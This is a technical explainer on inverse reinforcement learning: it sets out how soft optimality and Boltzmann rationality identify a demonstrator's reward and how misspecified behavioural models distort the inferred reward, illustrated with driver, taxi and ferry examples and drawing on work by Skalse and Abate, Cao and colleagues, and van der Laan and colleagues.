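$$\sum_a p(a)\,U(a) - \alpha\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p(a) \propto p_0(a)\,e^{U(a)/\alpha}.$$

If all actions are equally likely by default, this is the softmax. Cundy and Filan describe such an agent as starting out indifferent and using limited energy to find out which actions are good.

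For a sequence of decisions, this cost does not always lead to soft optimality. With a uniform default, the cost of a decision is $\alpha(\log|\mathcal{A}(s)| - H)$, where $|\mathcal{A}(s)|$ is the number of available actions. If that number and the number of decisions never vary, the $\log|\mathcal{A}(s)|$ terms add up to a constant, so the demonstrator is softly optimal. Otherwise, having more options adds to the cost, exactly as in Fudenberg and Strzalecki's model with $\kappa = 1$, and the room with four exits no longer gets a bonus.

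A default can also look like a preference. Suppose the driver chooses the 23-minute river road over the 20-minute motorway on two mornings in ten. With a uniform default and a temperature of 2 minutes, these choices imply that the view is worth about 0.2 minutes. But if habit alone would have put the driver on the river road 20% of the time, the same choices imply that both roads are equally good, so the view must be worth the 3 extra minutes.

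Matějka and McKay (2015) give a related derivation in economics, in which people first decide how much to learn about their options and then choose. Rawat and Rust consider it a better explanation than a taste for entropy, since it isn't clear why anyone would care how random their own policy is. But it covers only one-off choices. Extending it to sequences would require tracking what the person has learned so far, which the ordinary soft Bellman equations do not do.

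Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the softmax more simply from *satisficing*, Herbert Simon's term for settling for a good enough option. They assume that a person's average reward falls short of the best possible by some amount $\epsilon$, and choose the highest-entropy distribution that meets this condition. The softmax's temperature rises with $\epsilon$. If two roads take 20 and 25 minutes and are otherwise identical, a driver who loses half a minute on average has a temperature of 2.3 minutes, and one who loses a full minute has a temperature of 3.6 minutes.

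This argument is less psychological than it may seem. Simon's satisficer accepts any option above a threshold, and might well take the 25-minute road more often than a 23-minute one because the slower road came to mind first. The assumption about average reward allows this. The softmax appears only when the observer maximises entropy, so the derivation still relies on the observer's rule for making predictions.

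Skalse and Abate suggest another link to bounded rationality: people with limited abilities avoid plans that a mistake could easily ruin. In their example, a traveller prefers a direct train to a route with several changes that would be slightly faster if nothing went wrong. They say the entropy bonus roughly captures this kind of caution.

Whether it does depends on how the modeller lists the options. Suppose the direct train takes 60 minutes and a route with two changes takes 50. At each change the traveller can board the right train or a wrong one, which adds 30 minutes. For a temperature of 10 minutes, the table compares four ways to value the route with changes. The direct train is counted as having no decisions.

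| How the traveller values the two changes | Equivalent journey time | Chance of choosing the route with changes |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes no mistakes (Boltzmann rationality) | 50.0 minutes | 73% |
| Adds the entropy bonus (soft optimality) | 49.0 minutes | 75% |
| Expects to make some mistakes | 52.8 minutes | 67% |
| Pays for deliberation, with a uniform default | 62.9 minutes | 43% |

Soft optimality makes the route with changes slightly more attractive, because every decision adds a bonus, even one where the only alternative is a mistake. But if the direct train also involved two decisions between equally good options, such as which of two seats to take, its bonus would be much larger, and the chance of choosing the route with changes would be 43%. Skalse and Abate's argument therefore works when both plans involve the same number of decisions with the same number of options. This is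 often true in a grid world where every square allows the same four moves, but it is true of few real journeys.

### Is the variation error or preference?

Choice data alone cannot show whether a softly optimal pattern comes from hidden factors or from limited deliberation. Kang proves that the Gumbel-shock model and the entropy-bonus model give the same action values, policy and distribution of trajectories for any reward. This result also covers the case where deliberation takes effort, provided the number of options never varies. More recordings of the same kind would therefore fit both explanations equally well. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, accordingly treat the two as one model when they work out how precisely its implications can be estimated from data.

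The explanations have different implications for what would help the demonstrator, including whether the driver would benefit from an app that always chose the motorway. At a temperature of 2 minutes, the driver, who takes the river road two mornings in ten, finds the motorway better by 2.8 minutes on average.

If the driver was responding to hidden factors, the app leaves the driver worse off by 0.45 minutes per trip, because it ignores the mornings when the river road was better. If choosing the river road was a mistake, the app saves 0.55 minutes per trip. If deliberating also took effort, the app saves that effort too, and the total gain is 0.94 minutes. The data and the estimated rewards are the same in all three cases.

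An app without data on the hidden factors should still pick the motorway if it has to choose, because that road is better on average. The practical question is whether the app should leave the choice to the driver.

Other kinds of evidence could help show whether the variation comes from hidden factors or error. If the choices become more predictable when the observer records errands and appointments, hidden factors probably caused some of the variation. If they become more predictable when the driver has more time to think, some of it was probably error. Neither test is conclusive, since someone with more time may also notice new reasons to prefer the river road.

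Some mistakes are too regular to count as noise. Cundy and Filan describe someone crossing a city who considers only walking or taking a taxi, because those have worked before, and never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle, which might be fastest. An observer who assumes the person weighed every option would wrongly infer that they like sitting in taxis.

### The objection to noise around a fixed reward

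*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that human motivation is not a fixed utility function plus noise, partly because people depart from optimal choice in systematic ways. For example, they fear losses more than they value equal gains, and they misjudge very small probabilities. Collecting more data tends to average out random errors, but not systematic ones. If someone buys lottery tickets because they overestimate the chance of winning, an observer may conclude that they enjoy gambling.

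They also argue that some values have no common scale. One of their examples is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one with material security but no political freedom. A person may think neither option is better and still not think they are equally good. A softmax can represent this person only as indifferent or as having a preference hidden by noise.

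Suppose someone is equally likely to accept an interesting job or a well-paid one, and raising the well-paid job's salary by £500 doesn't change those odds. If two jobs are identical except that one pays £500 more, the same person nearly always takes the better-paid one. A softmax with a single temperature can't fit both patterns, because it implies that the extra £500 multiplies the odds of choosing a job by the same factor in each case.

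A defender of a common scale can reply that identical jobs share their hidden factors and very different jobs don't, so correlated shocks would explain both choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would presumably answer that this fits the choices but misdescribes the person, who may have no settled preference for the observer to find. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and from values such as honesty or beauty. They propose modelling a decision in three stages: a person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs those standards against each other where possible, and then acts.

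The objection matters little when the softmax is used to predict behaviour, since the minimax theorem makes no assumption about motives. It is much more serious when the softmax is used to infer preferences. Even there, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that utility functions are useful in practice because they are compact, while a full list of someone's comparisons would take up enormous space and give little guidance about new choices. They also favour *resource rationality*, which explains many apparent biases as sensible uses of limited time and computation. Ortega and Braun's model is a simple example of this idea, though a richer account would have to specify which shortcuts people take.

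The objection matters more in some domains than in others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider reward learning suitable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Choosing a route to work probably qualifies, since most drivers can say roughly how many extra minutes a pleasant view is worth, but choosing which country to live in may not.

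## How much of the reward does soft optimality identify?

Suppose the demonstrator is softly optimal and the observer has unlimited data. A softly optimal demonstrator takes every action some of the time, so if it can get from any state to any other, it eventually tries every action in every state. Cao and colleagues note that the observer can then find the exact policy and transition probabilities by counting. If the observer also knows the temperature and the discount factor, any remaining uncertainty about the reward is inherent in the problem.

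To see how much doubt remains, take the soft Bellman equations with the temperature written out. They give $\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) = Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) - V^{\text{soft}}(s)$. Replacing $Q^{\text{soft}}$ by the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and rearranging, gives

$$r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + V^{\text{soft}}(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\text{soft}}(s').$$

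The observer knows everything on the right except the soft values, and Cao and colleagues prove that these can be anything. Choose any function $v(s)$, put it in place of $V^{\text{soft}}$, and call the result $r$. If $v$ is the soft value for this reward, it must satisfy the soft Bellman equation, and it does:

$$\alpha \log \sum_a \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')\big]\Big) = \alpha \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, e^{v(s)/\alpha} = v(s).$$

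With $\gamma$ below 1 the equation has only one solution, so $v$ is the soft value and $\pi$ is the softly optimal policy. The terms in $v$ are potential shaping, with $-v$ as the potential, so a softly optimal policy determines the reward up to potential shaping. Counting gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ unknown rewards, but the policy has only $n(k-1)$ independent probabilities because those in each state add up to 1, which leaves one undetermined number per state.

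Suppose the taxi driver who works between the station and the airport now chooses the station 80% of the time from either place, and that the discount factor is 0.9 and the temperature is 1. Both rewards in the table fit this behaviour exactly.

| Driver's choice | Reward if $v$ is 0 everywhere | Reward if $v$ is 2.23 at the station and 16.09 at the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the station | −0.22 | 0 |
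| Station to airport | −1.61 | −13.86 |
| Airport to station | −0.22 | 13.86 |
| Stay at the airport | −1.61 | 0 |

One reward describes a driver who prefers the station. The other describes a driver who gets nothing for waiting, earns a large fare on the way to the station and pays the same amount to go back.

### The logarithm of the policy as a reward

If $v$ is zero everywhere, the reward is $\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$. Van der Laan and colleagues build their method on this choice. Every state then has a soft value of zero, because dividing the reward by $\alpha$ and exponentiating gives the action probabilities, which add up to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. The demonstrator therefore has no reason to prefer one future to another and chooses by the immediate reward alone, with probabilities given by the softmax of $\log \pi$, which is $\pi$.

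None of this depends on the discount factor, so the same reward fits whether the demonstrator plans years ahead or not at all. The observer therefore can't infer the discount factor from choices alone, and van der Laan and colleagues assume the observer already knows it.

The check also works for any policy that gives every action some probability. The driver who draws a road from a hat each morning is softly optimal for a reward equal to the logarithm of each road's proportion in the hat. Unless the observer restricts the form of the reward, no behaviour from such a policy can count as evidence against soft optimality.

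So far the reward has depended on the state and the action. Skalse and Abate let it depend on the next state too, which adds another ambiguity. Suppose a ferry sails on half of all days. A driver who heads for it might get a reward of 2 whether or not it sails, or 4 if it sails and 0 if it doesn't. The average is 2 either way, and only the average affects the driver's choice. Skalse and Abate prove that a softly optimal policy determines the reward exactly up to potential shaping and this kind of reallocation among possible next states. The same is true of Boltzmann rationality, although a given policy implies a different set of rewards. Under Boltzmann rationality, the counterpart of the log-policy reward is $\alpha$ times the logarithm of the ratio of each action's probability to that of the most likely action.

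Neither ambiguity changes how the reward ranks policies in the original environment, so a softly optimal policy determines the ranking of all policies, including those nobody has followed. An unknown temperature doesn't change the ranking either, because it only multiplies the reward by a positive constant.

Under hard optimality the observer learns much less. A driver who always takes the motorway reveals that it is at least as good as the river road and the back street, but not which of the other two is better. Skalse and Abate show that optimal behaviour cannot in general reveal the ranking of policies, except when there is a single state with two actions. Optimal behaviour may not even reveal every optimal policy, because a driver who is indifferent between two roads may use only one. If the driver instead uses the three roads on 70%, 20% and 10% of mornings, an observer who assumes a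 softmax can infer that the motorway is better than the river road by 1.25 and the river road better than the back street by 0.69, in units of the temperature.

### Why mistakes are informative

The extra information comes from the noise. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove that Boltzmann-rational choices can reveal everything about a reward when perfect choices reveal nothing. Their example has one state and two actions. One action pays $\theta$, an unknown whole number between 1 and $N$, and the other pays nothing. A perfectly optimal demonstrator takes the paying action whatever $\theta$ is, so its behaviour is no help in finding $\theta$. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes it with probability

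$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\theta}},$$

which is different for every $\theta$. With $\beta = 1$, the probability is 73% if $\theta$ is 1, 88% if it is 2 and 95% if it is 3. An observer who knows the probability can work out $\theta$. Chan and colleagues state the result in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing the policy reduces uncertainty about the reward. It is zero for the perfect demonstrator and $\log N$, the most possible, for the Boltzmann-rational one. Because there is only one decision, the result covers soft optimality too.

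The proposition assumes that the observer knows the policy exactly, but with real data the observer has to estimate it from a limited number of choices. If $\theta$ is 9, the demonstrator takes the worse action about once in 8,100 choices, and if it is 10, about once in 22,000. Telling these apart would take tens of thousands of observations. A demonstrator who chooses almost at random also reveals little about $\theta$, because the choice probabilities hardly change with it. For a known $\beta$, each choice gives the most information about $\theta$ when the demonstrator takes the worse action about 8% of the time. Chan and colleagues also found in simulations that some imperfect demonstrators revealed more than perfect ones.

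More importantly, the noise must have exactly the assumed form. The observer can infer $\theta$ only because mistakes that lose more reward are rarer, by a known amount. Suppose the demonstrator instead presses the wrong button 10% of the time, regardless of how much reward that loses. An observer who assumes a softmax with $\beta = 1$ infers that $\theta$ is about 2.2, whether it is really 1 or 100.

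Less obvious differences in the assumed noise also matter. Suppose a person picks the preferred option 99.9% of the time in one choice and 90% of the time in another. If Gumbel shocks cause the variation, the preferred option's advantage is 3.1 times as large in the first choice as in the second. If the shocks are normally distributed, it is 2.4 times as large. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an observer can benefit from someone's irrationality only with a precise model of it.

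### Moving the reward to a new environment

In the original environment, potential shaping doesn't change how policies rank. Each step subtracts the discounted value $v$ of the next state and the following step adds it back, so the return of every policy shifts by the same amount. This cancellation depends on the transition probabilities and the discount factor staying the same.

The log-policy reward makes every soft value zero under any dynamics, so a softly optimal agent with this reward repeats the demonstrator's action probabilities even when the dynamics change, just as an agent that copied the policy directly would. For example, a driver might turn left 80% of the time because the left turn leads to the station. If the city then reroutes that road to a dead end, the agent still turns left 80% of the time.

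Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem. Suppose we use the two taxi rewards in the table to predict the choices of a less patient driver, with a discount factor of 0.5. Under the log-policy reward, the driver chooses the station 80% of the time, as before. Under the reward with the large fares, the driver chooses it 99.9% of the time, because the fare comes immediately and a less patient driver gives less weight to paying for the return trip later.

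When the reward depends on the next state, the problem is reallocation between outcomes. The ferry in the earlier example sails on half of all days. Suppose the true reward is 2 whether or not it sails. A reward of −10 for sailing and 14 for staying in port also averages 2, so it fits the same behaviour. If a new timetable has the ferry sail every day, the true reward is still 2 but the inferred one is −10. With −1,000 for sailing and 1,004 for staying in port, even one extra sailing in a hundred days lowers the inferred average from 2 to about −18.

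Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this. For any observed policy and any change in the dynamics, however small, two rewards can both fit the behaviour but be as far apart in the new environment as Skalse and Abate's distance measure allows. They prove the same for any change in the discount factor, as long as actions have some effect on the next state. These are worst cases, and no sensible method would choose −1,000 and 1,004 for a ferry. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards can avoid some of these failures, if the true reward is still allowed.

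Chan and colleagues give an example where such a restriction works. One action leads to a state with reward $\theta$, the only unknown, and the other to a state with reward $-1$. A perfect demonstrator always chooses the first action. In a new environment, the agent can either accept a reward of 0 or gamble, with a 2/7 chance of reaching the state with reward $\theta$ and a reward of $-1$ if it fails. The gamble is worthwhile only if $\theta$ is at least 3. Copying the perfect demonstrator doesn't help the agent decide whether to gamble, but a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's choices in the original environment would have revealed $\theta$.

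### Removing the remaining ambiguity

Economists often fix the reward of one reference action in every state, for example by giving the option of buying nothing a reward of zero. Let $W(s)$ be the expected return, under the log-policy reward, of taking the reference action forever. If the reference action's true reward is zero, the reward of every other action follows:

$$r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, W(s') - W(s).$$

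This compares taking action $a$ once and the reference action afterwards with always taking the reference action. Van der Laan and colleagues generalise the idea by fixing the average reward in each state under any chosen reference policy. The average need not be zero and could come from separate data with measured rewards.

Fixing a reward in this way makes an assumption about the world, and a wrong assumption can lead to wrong predictions. If driving to the airport has a reward of zero, driving to the station has a reward of 1.39 from either place, which gives the log-policy reward plus a constant. If staying put has a reward of zero instead, we get the reward with the large fares. Both rewards fit the taxi driver's choices equally well, but as we saw, they lead to different predictions about an impatient driver.

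Another solution is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. The taxi driver's choices then imply that the station is better than the airport by $\log 4 / 0.9 = 1.54$. Under hard optimality, the same assumption implied only that the station was at least as good. The assumption is also testable, because no state-only reward would fit if the driver chose the station 80% of the time from the station but 60% from the airport.

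Cao and colleagues give the conditions under which a state-only reward is unique up to a constant. In the simplest case, every action has only one possible outcome. Two states are linked if the demonstrator can reach either in one step from the same state, and the reward is unique up to a constant if chains of links connect all the states. The links don't connect all the states if, say, a driver always alternates between morning and evening stands. Adding 1 to the reward of every morning stand and subtracting $1/\gamma$ from that of every evening stand would then not change the driver's choices.

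The observer can also watch the same reward at work under different conditions. Suppose two demonstrators share a reward but have different discount factors or face different dynamics. Each policy gives an expression for the reward in terms of that demonstrator's unknown soft values, $v$ or $\tilde v$, and the two expressions must agree:

$$\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') = \alpha \log \tilde\pi(a \mid s) + \tilde v(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde T(s' \mid s,a)\, \tilde v(s').$$

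There is one such equation for every state and action, but only two unknowns per state. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is unique up to a constant if the two settings are *value-distinguishing*. This means that when the two policy terms are removed from the equation, every solution has $v$ or $\tilde v$ constant across states. The condition generally holds if the actions vary enough in how they affect where the demonstrator goes next. Cao and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Amin and Singh, who did not assume a softly optimal demonstrator. In that work, the observer had to choose suitable environments, and recovered a state-only reward up to its scale and a constant.

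In the taxi example, a second driver with the same reward and a discount factor of 0.5 is enough. That driver's log-odds of choosing the station equal $\log 4$ plus 0.4 times the amount by which $v$ is higher at the airport, so an observer can infer the missing number from the choices. But if the second driver's discount factor were 0.89, the multiplier would be 0.01 instead of 0.4, and an error of only 0.05 in the log-odds would shift the inferred difference by 5. Cao and colleagues warn that statistical errors make this sensitivity a serious practical concern. The method also requires the two drivers to have the same reward and the observer to know both discount factors and the common temperature.

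A deadline can replace a second demonstrator. Only immediate rewards matter in the taxi driver's last choice before retiring, so the choice probabilities show how the rewards of the two trips compare from each place. One step earlier, the driver also considers which place is better for the last choice, and the change in probabilities shows how much better it is. Cao and colleagues prove that, with a deadline, the reward is unique up to a constant if it does not change over time, the observer knows the reward at the deadline, and the demonstrator can spend its time in sufficiently varied ways before then.

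### Comparing policies without knowing the reward

Many practical questions don't require knowing the reward. In the November 2026 revision of their paper, van der Laan and colleagues prove that the log-policy reward gives the correct difference in expected return between any two policies if the dynamics and the discount factor are the demonstrator's own. Potential shaping shifts both returns equally, so it cancels in the difference. The result also applies to policies that the demonstrator would adopt if someone removed an option.

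For the driver who splits mornings 70%, 20% and 10% between the three roads, the log-policy rewards are −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30, which average −0.80 over the driver's mornings. If the city closes the back street, the driver uses the motorway on 78% of mornings and the river road on 22%, and the average rises to −0.64. The gain of 0.17 is about 0.4 minutes at the temperature of 2.6 minutes estimated earlier.

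This gain does not show that the closure helps the driver, because the comparison leaves out the entropy bonus. Including the bonus turns the gain into a loss of 0.11, or about 0.3 minutes. As with the app that always chose the motorway, the right figure depends on whether the driver had hidden reasons or was making mistakes.

With limited data, the observer must estimate the policy, and a flexible method such as a neural network introduces a bias that ordinary confidence intervals ignore. van der Laan and colleagues correct for it. To estimate the return of a given policy $\pi$ under the log-policy reward, let $\hat\pi_0$ be the estimate of the demonstrator's policy and $\hat r = \log \hat\pi_0$. Let $\hat q$ and $\hat V$ be the estimated action values and values of $\pi$. The estimator is

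$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat V(S_{i,0}) + \text{average of } \hat\rho(S)\Big[w\,\big(\hat r(S,A) + \gamma \hat V(S') - \hat q(S,A)\big) + w - 1\Big], \qquad w = \frac{\pi(A \mid S)}{\hat\pi_0(A \mid S)},$$

where the first sum runs over the starting states of the $n$ trajectories and the average runs over all recorded steps. The weight $\hat\rho(S)$ adjusts for how often $\pi$ would visit each state, with later visits discounted, compared with the data. If $\hat\pi_0$ is right, $w - 1$ averages zero, so any other average signals an error in the estimated policy. The term in round brackets does the same for errors in the estimated action values.

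After this correction, the remaining bias depends on squares and products of the estimation errors. If each error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, the bias becomes negligible next to the sampling error, which shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. The estimate is then approximately normal, and the spread of the trajectories' individual contributions gives a standard error and a 95% confidence interval. The proof requires fitting the estimates on separate trajectories and assumes that no action's probability gets too close to zero. The interval covers only sampling error. If the demonstrator is not softly optimal, the interval may still be accurate for the quantity being estimated, but that quantity may not reflect what the demonstrator wants.

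In simulations with 10,000 trajectories, the correction reduced the bias for a fixed policy from 0.082 to 0.014, and the 95% intervals contained the true value in 97% of 300 runs. For an agent that reoptimises after a change to its options, they did so in 94% of runs with 10,000 trajectories but only 90% with 2,500.

van der Laan and colleagues also applied the method to American survey data from 1987, covering 731 episodes of illness among employed people who decided each day whether to work and whether to see a physician. They estimated what would happen if nobody could see a physician during the first three days. With a discount factor of 0.95, the discounted number of visits per episode falls by 0.225, with a 95% interval from 0.197 to 0.253. The average reward rises by 0.38, though as with the back street, this leaves out whatever hidden reasons people had for going.

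The estimated rise in reward hardly depends on the assumed discount factor. It is 0.38 at a discount factor of 0.90 and 0.41 at 0.99. The estimated rewards themselves vary much more with it. Van der Laan and colleagues set the reward of working without seeing a physician to zero. They then estimate that staying at home without a visit on the first day of illness is worth 0.18 at a discount factor of 0.90, 0.46 at 0.95 and 0.86 at 0.99.

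## How wrong can the inferred reward be if the behavioural model is wrong?

If a demonstrator is softly optimal and the observer assumes this, the observer can infer from the demonstrator's behaviour how its reward ranks all policies. Nobody is exactly softly optimal, so we need to know which departures from the model make the inference unreliable.

In 2023, Skalse and Abate framed this as a mismatch between two behavioural models. The observer assumes a model $f$, which turns each reward function into a policy, while the demonstrator really follows another model, $g$. If the true reward is $R^*$, the observer sees the policy $g(R^*)$ and infers a reward $\hat R$ that would explain it under the assumed model:

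$$f(\hat R) = g(R^*).$$

The assumed model is robust to this mistake if every such $\hat R$ is equivalent to $R^*$, whatever $R^*$ is, and two further conditions hold. First, the observer must also infer an equivalent reward when the assumed model is right. This excludes demonstrators who happen to avoid the behaviour from which the model cannot tell inequivalent rewards apart. Second, the demonstrator must never do anything that is impossible under the assumed model, because the inferred reward would then depend on the learning algorithm.

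The rewards $\hat R$ and $R^*$ are equivalent in a weak sense if they have the same optimal policies, so that fully maximising $\hat R$ also maximises $R^*$. They are equivalent in a stronger sense if they rank all policies in the same order, including imperfect ones. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards give the same ranking exactly when potential shaping, reallocation among possible next states and multiplication by a positive constant can turn one into the other.

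### What each model tolerates

The table gives the conditions under which an observer with the wrong model still gets an equivalent reward.

| Assumed model | Right optimal policies | Right ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Hard optimality | Never | Never |
| Boltzmann rationality | The best action is the most frequent in every state | The demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational at some other temperature |
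| Soft optimality | The log-policy reward has the right optimal policies | The demonstrator is softly optimal at some other temperature |

Hard optimality fails in the last column because, as we saw, optimal behaviour generally doesn't reveal the ranking even when the model is right. It also fails in the middle column. Suppose that a perfectly optimal demonstrator uses every action that ties for best. Each pattern of actions then corresponds to exactly one class of rewards with the same optimal policies. The observer can therefore always infer the right class only if the demonstrator uses exactly the best actions, which would make the demonstrator perfectly optimal. This result applies only to exact hard optimality, and not to methods with slack variables or declared limits on suboptimality, which assume less.

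An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality infers the optimal action values from the logarithms of the action probabilities, and so concludes that the most frequent action in each state is the best. This conclusion is correct for any demonstrator who takes the best action most often and gives every action some probability. (If several actions tie for best, the demonstrator must take them equally often.) For example, if a demonstrator presses the wrong button 10% of the time, the observer misjudges the size of the reward but still correctly infers which button is better.

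The observer is more likely to get the full ranking of options wrong than the best option. Suppose a driver takes the motorway on 70% of mornings, the back street on 20% and the river road on 10%, but takes the back street only out of habit and would be better off on the river road. The observer correctly infers that the motorway is best, but ranks the back street second, and would recommend the wrong road if the motorway closed.

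Skalse and Abate found it hard to say intuitively when assuming soft optimality leads to the right optimal policies. The reward $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ makes this easier to see, because it fits any demonstrator policy $\pi$ that gives every action some probability. The inferred optimal policy is therefore the one that maximises the expected discounted sum of this reward. On a road map without discounting, it follows the demonstrator's most probable route. If we assume Boltzmann rationality instead, the inferred best route follows the demonstrator's most common turn at each junction.

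The best route can differ from the one a driver takes most often. Suppose a driver takes the best turn 70% of the time at every junction. The best route has four junctions, and a wrong turn at the first leads to a slower road that runs straight to the destination. The driver completes the best route with probability $0.7^4$, or 24%, and takes the slow road with probability 30%. An observer who assumes soft optimality infers that the slow road is better, while one who assumes Boltzmann rationality correctly infers that it is worse.

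Skalse and Abate rank soft optimality between Boltzmann rationality and hard optimality in robustness to misspecification. It tolerates some mistakes in the behavioural model, unlike hard optimality. But a softly optimal demonstrator may prefer a worse action that leads to more options, as in the room with four exits, so the observer can't assume the most frequent action is the best. The ranking is only rough, because if the demonstrator really is softly optimal, assuming Boltzmann rationality can give the wrong optimal policies, whereas assuming soft optimality with the wrong temperature can't.

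As we saw, a wrong temperature leaves the ranking unchanged. This holds even if the true temperature depends on the reward function, for example because the demonstrator chooses more carefully when more is at stake overall. But the true temperature must be the same in every state. No single temperature describes a driver who is careful on the motorway and careless in town, so the ranking inferred from that driver may be wrong.

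This guarantee covers only the original environment. In the river road example, the motorway is the better road under all the estimates made at different temperatures, but only some of those estimates imply that the driver likes the view.

### A wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics

All three models fail if the observer has the wrong discount factor or the wrong transition probabilities, however small the error. The only exception, which applies to the discount factor, is an environment where actions don't affect the next state. Behaviour determines the reward only up to potential shaping, and potential shaping preserves the ranking only at the discount factor used in its formula.

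Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, explain this with three states, where an agent can go straight from the first to the last or pass through the middle one. Suppose the agent is a driver who can go straight to work, for a reward of 1, or stop at a petrol station on the way, for no reward. The driver's discount factor is 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.89. One reward that fits the driver's behaviour is 1 for going straight to work, −890 for driving to the petrol station and 1,000 for driving on from there. At the assumed discount factor, the stop is worth −890 + 0.89 × 1,000 = 0, the same as under the true reward. At the driver's real discount factor it is worth 10, so an agent that maximised this reward would always stop for petrol.

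Wrong dynamics cause trouble in a similar way, because reward can be reallocated among possible next states. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent moves around a grid with a slippery floor. When it tries to go right, it moves straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. Suppose the true reward is −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move to the right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. The average reward for trying to go right is then 1, so the agent goes right. An observer who thinks the floor isn't slippery infers that moving straight right is good, although its true reward is −1.

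Even an observer who knows the real dynamics may not know what the demonstrator believed. If a driver avoids the motorway because of a false report of a jam, an observer who uses the true travel times will misread the choice. The demonstrator's discount factor is even harder to know, because choices alone don't reveal it. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how much people discount the future vary fairly widely. There is also much evidence that people discount hyperbolically, which means they are more impatient over short delays than over long ones. All three models instead assume a constant rate.

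### How large can the error be?

In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to a nearly correct ranking. To check this, they needed a measure of distance between rewards. Euclidean distance is unsuitable because a reward and 100 times that reward are far apart but rank policies identically, while 0.001 and −0.001 times the same reward are close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

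The 2024 paper uses a measure called a STARC metric. For each reward $R$, consider all the rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping and reallocation among next states, and let $c(R)$ be the one with the smallest Euclidean length. Dividing $c(R)$ by its length gives a standardised reward $s(R)$, and the distance is

$$d(R_1, R_2) = \tfrac12 \,\lVert s(R_1) - s(R_2) \rVert.$$

The distance between two rewards is 0 if they rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. It equals $\sin(\theta/2)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the standardised rewards, so a distance of 0.5 corresponds to 60 degrees. Skalse and Abate's formula gives 0.71 for perpendicular rewards, although they describe 0.5 as nearly perpendicular.

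The distance $d$ limits how much harm the inferred reward can do. Suppose someone switches from one policy to another that the inferred reward ranks at least as high. The loss in true return, as a share of the difference in true return between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times $d$. At least one such switch loses at least a smaller constant times $d$. Any other measure with both properties equals $d$ up to constant factors.

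By this measure, even a tiny error in the discount factor or the dynamics can, in the worst case, leave the inferred reward about 0.5 away from the true one. This result applies to any behavioural model that predicts the same behaviour for rewards that differ by potential shaping or reallocation, so a more realistic model of human choice would probably have the same problem.

Other mistakes can have bounded effects. Under soft optimality and Boltzmann rationality, the error stays within $\epsilon$ exactly when the demonstrator behaves as the model predicts for a slightly different reward. Apart from changes that preserve the ranking, this reward may differ from the true one by at most

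$$\sin(2\arcsin \epsilon) \approx 2\epsilon$$

times the length of $c(R)$. (The 2024 paper gave about $\epsilon$, which Skalse and Abate corrected in their unified account that November.) To keep the error below 0.05, for example, the change can be at most about 10%. A softly optimal demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the goal therefore does little harm.

This condition is exact but hard to use, because the observer cannot independently check whether the reward that fits the behaviour is close to the true one. Hard optimality gives no such guarantee at small $\epsilon$, because the rewards that fit optimal behaviour can be far apart even when the model is right.

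Under soft optimality and Boltzmann rationality, the inferred reward can be far from the true one even when the demonstrator's behaviour is close to the model's predictions. Skalse and Abate prove that a model can rule this out only if rewards that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. No model meets this requirement if its policy changes smoothly with the reward, as it does in both of these models.

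Suppose the motorway is better than the river road by 0.01, in units of the temperature. The driver then takes it on 50.25% of mornings. If the river road were better by the same amount, the driver would take the motorway on 49.75%. The two rewards are opposites, at a distance of 1, but the behaviour differs by only half a percentage point. Distinguishing either share from an even split with reasonable confidence would take about 160,000 mornings.

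Requiring all rewards to have the same Euclidean length doesn't solve the problem, because potential shaping can make up almost all of that length while the part of the reward that affects the ranking remains tiny.

I think this result is less alarming than the one about discount factors, because the distance doesn't measure how much is at stake. An app that chose the wrong road for this driver would make each trip only 0.01 worse on average. We can also rule out such cases by putting a minimum and a maximum on the length of $c(R)$. With a finite number of states and actions, the soft and Boltzmann models are then robust to small enough changes in behaviour. The maximum is necessary because, as we saw, the behaviour of a nearly perfect demonstrator also reveals little about the reward.

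### Do the worst cases matter in practice?

The theorems assume the observer has unlimited data and so knows the policy exactly. With limited data, the estimated policy is always slightly wrong, even if the behavioural model is right. The example of the two nearly equal roads therefore applies to sampling error as well as to misspecification.

The theorems also allow any reward function. Few drivers would lose 890 units of reward for reaching a petrol station and gain 1,000 for leaving it, and an algorithm biased towards small rewards would never infer such a reward function. In their unified account, Skalse and Abate consider whether assumptions that restrict the reward function help.

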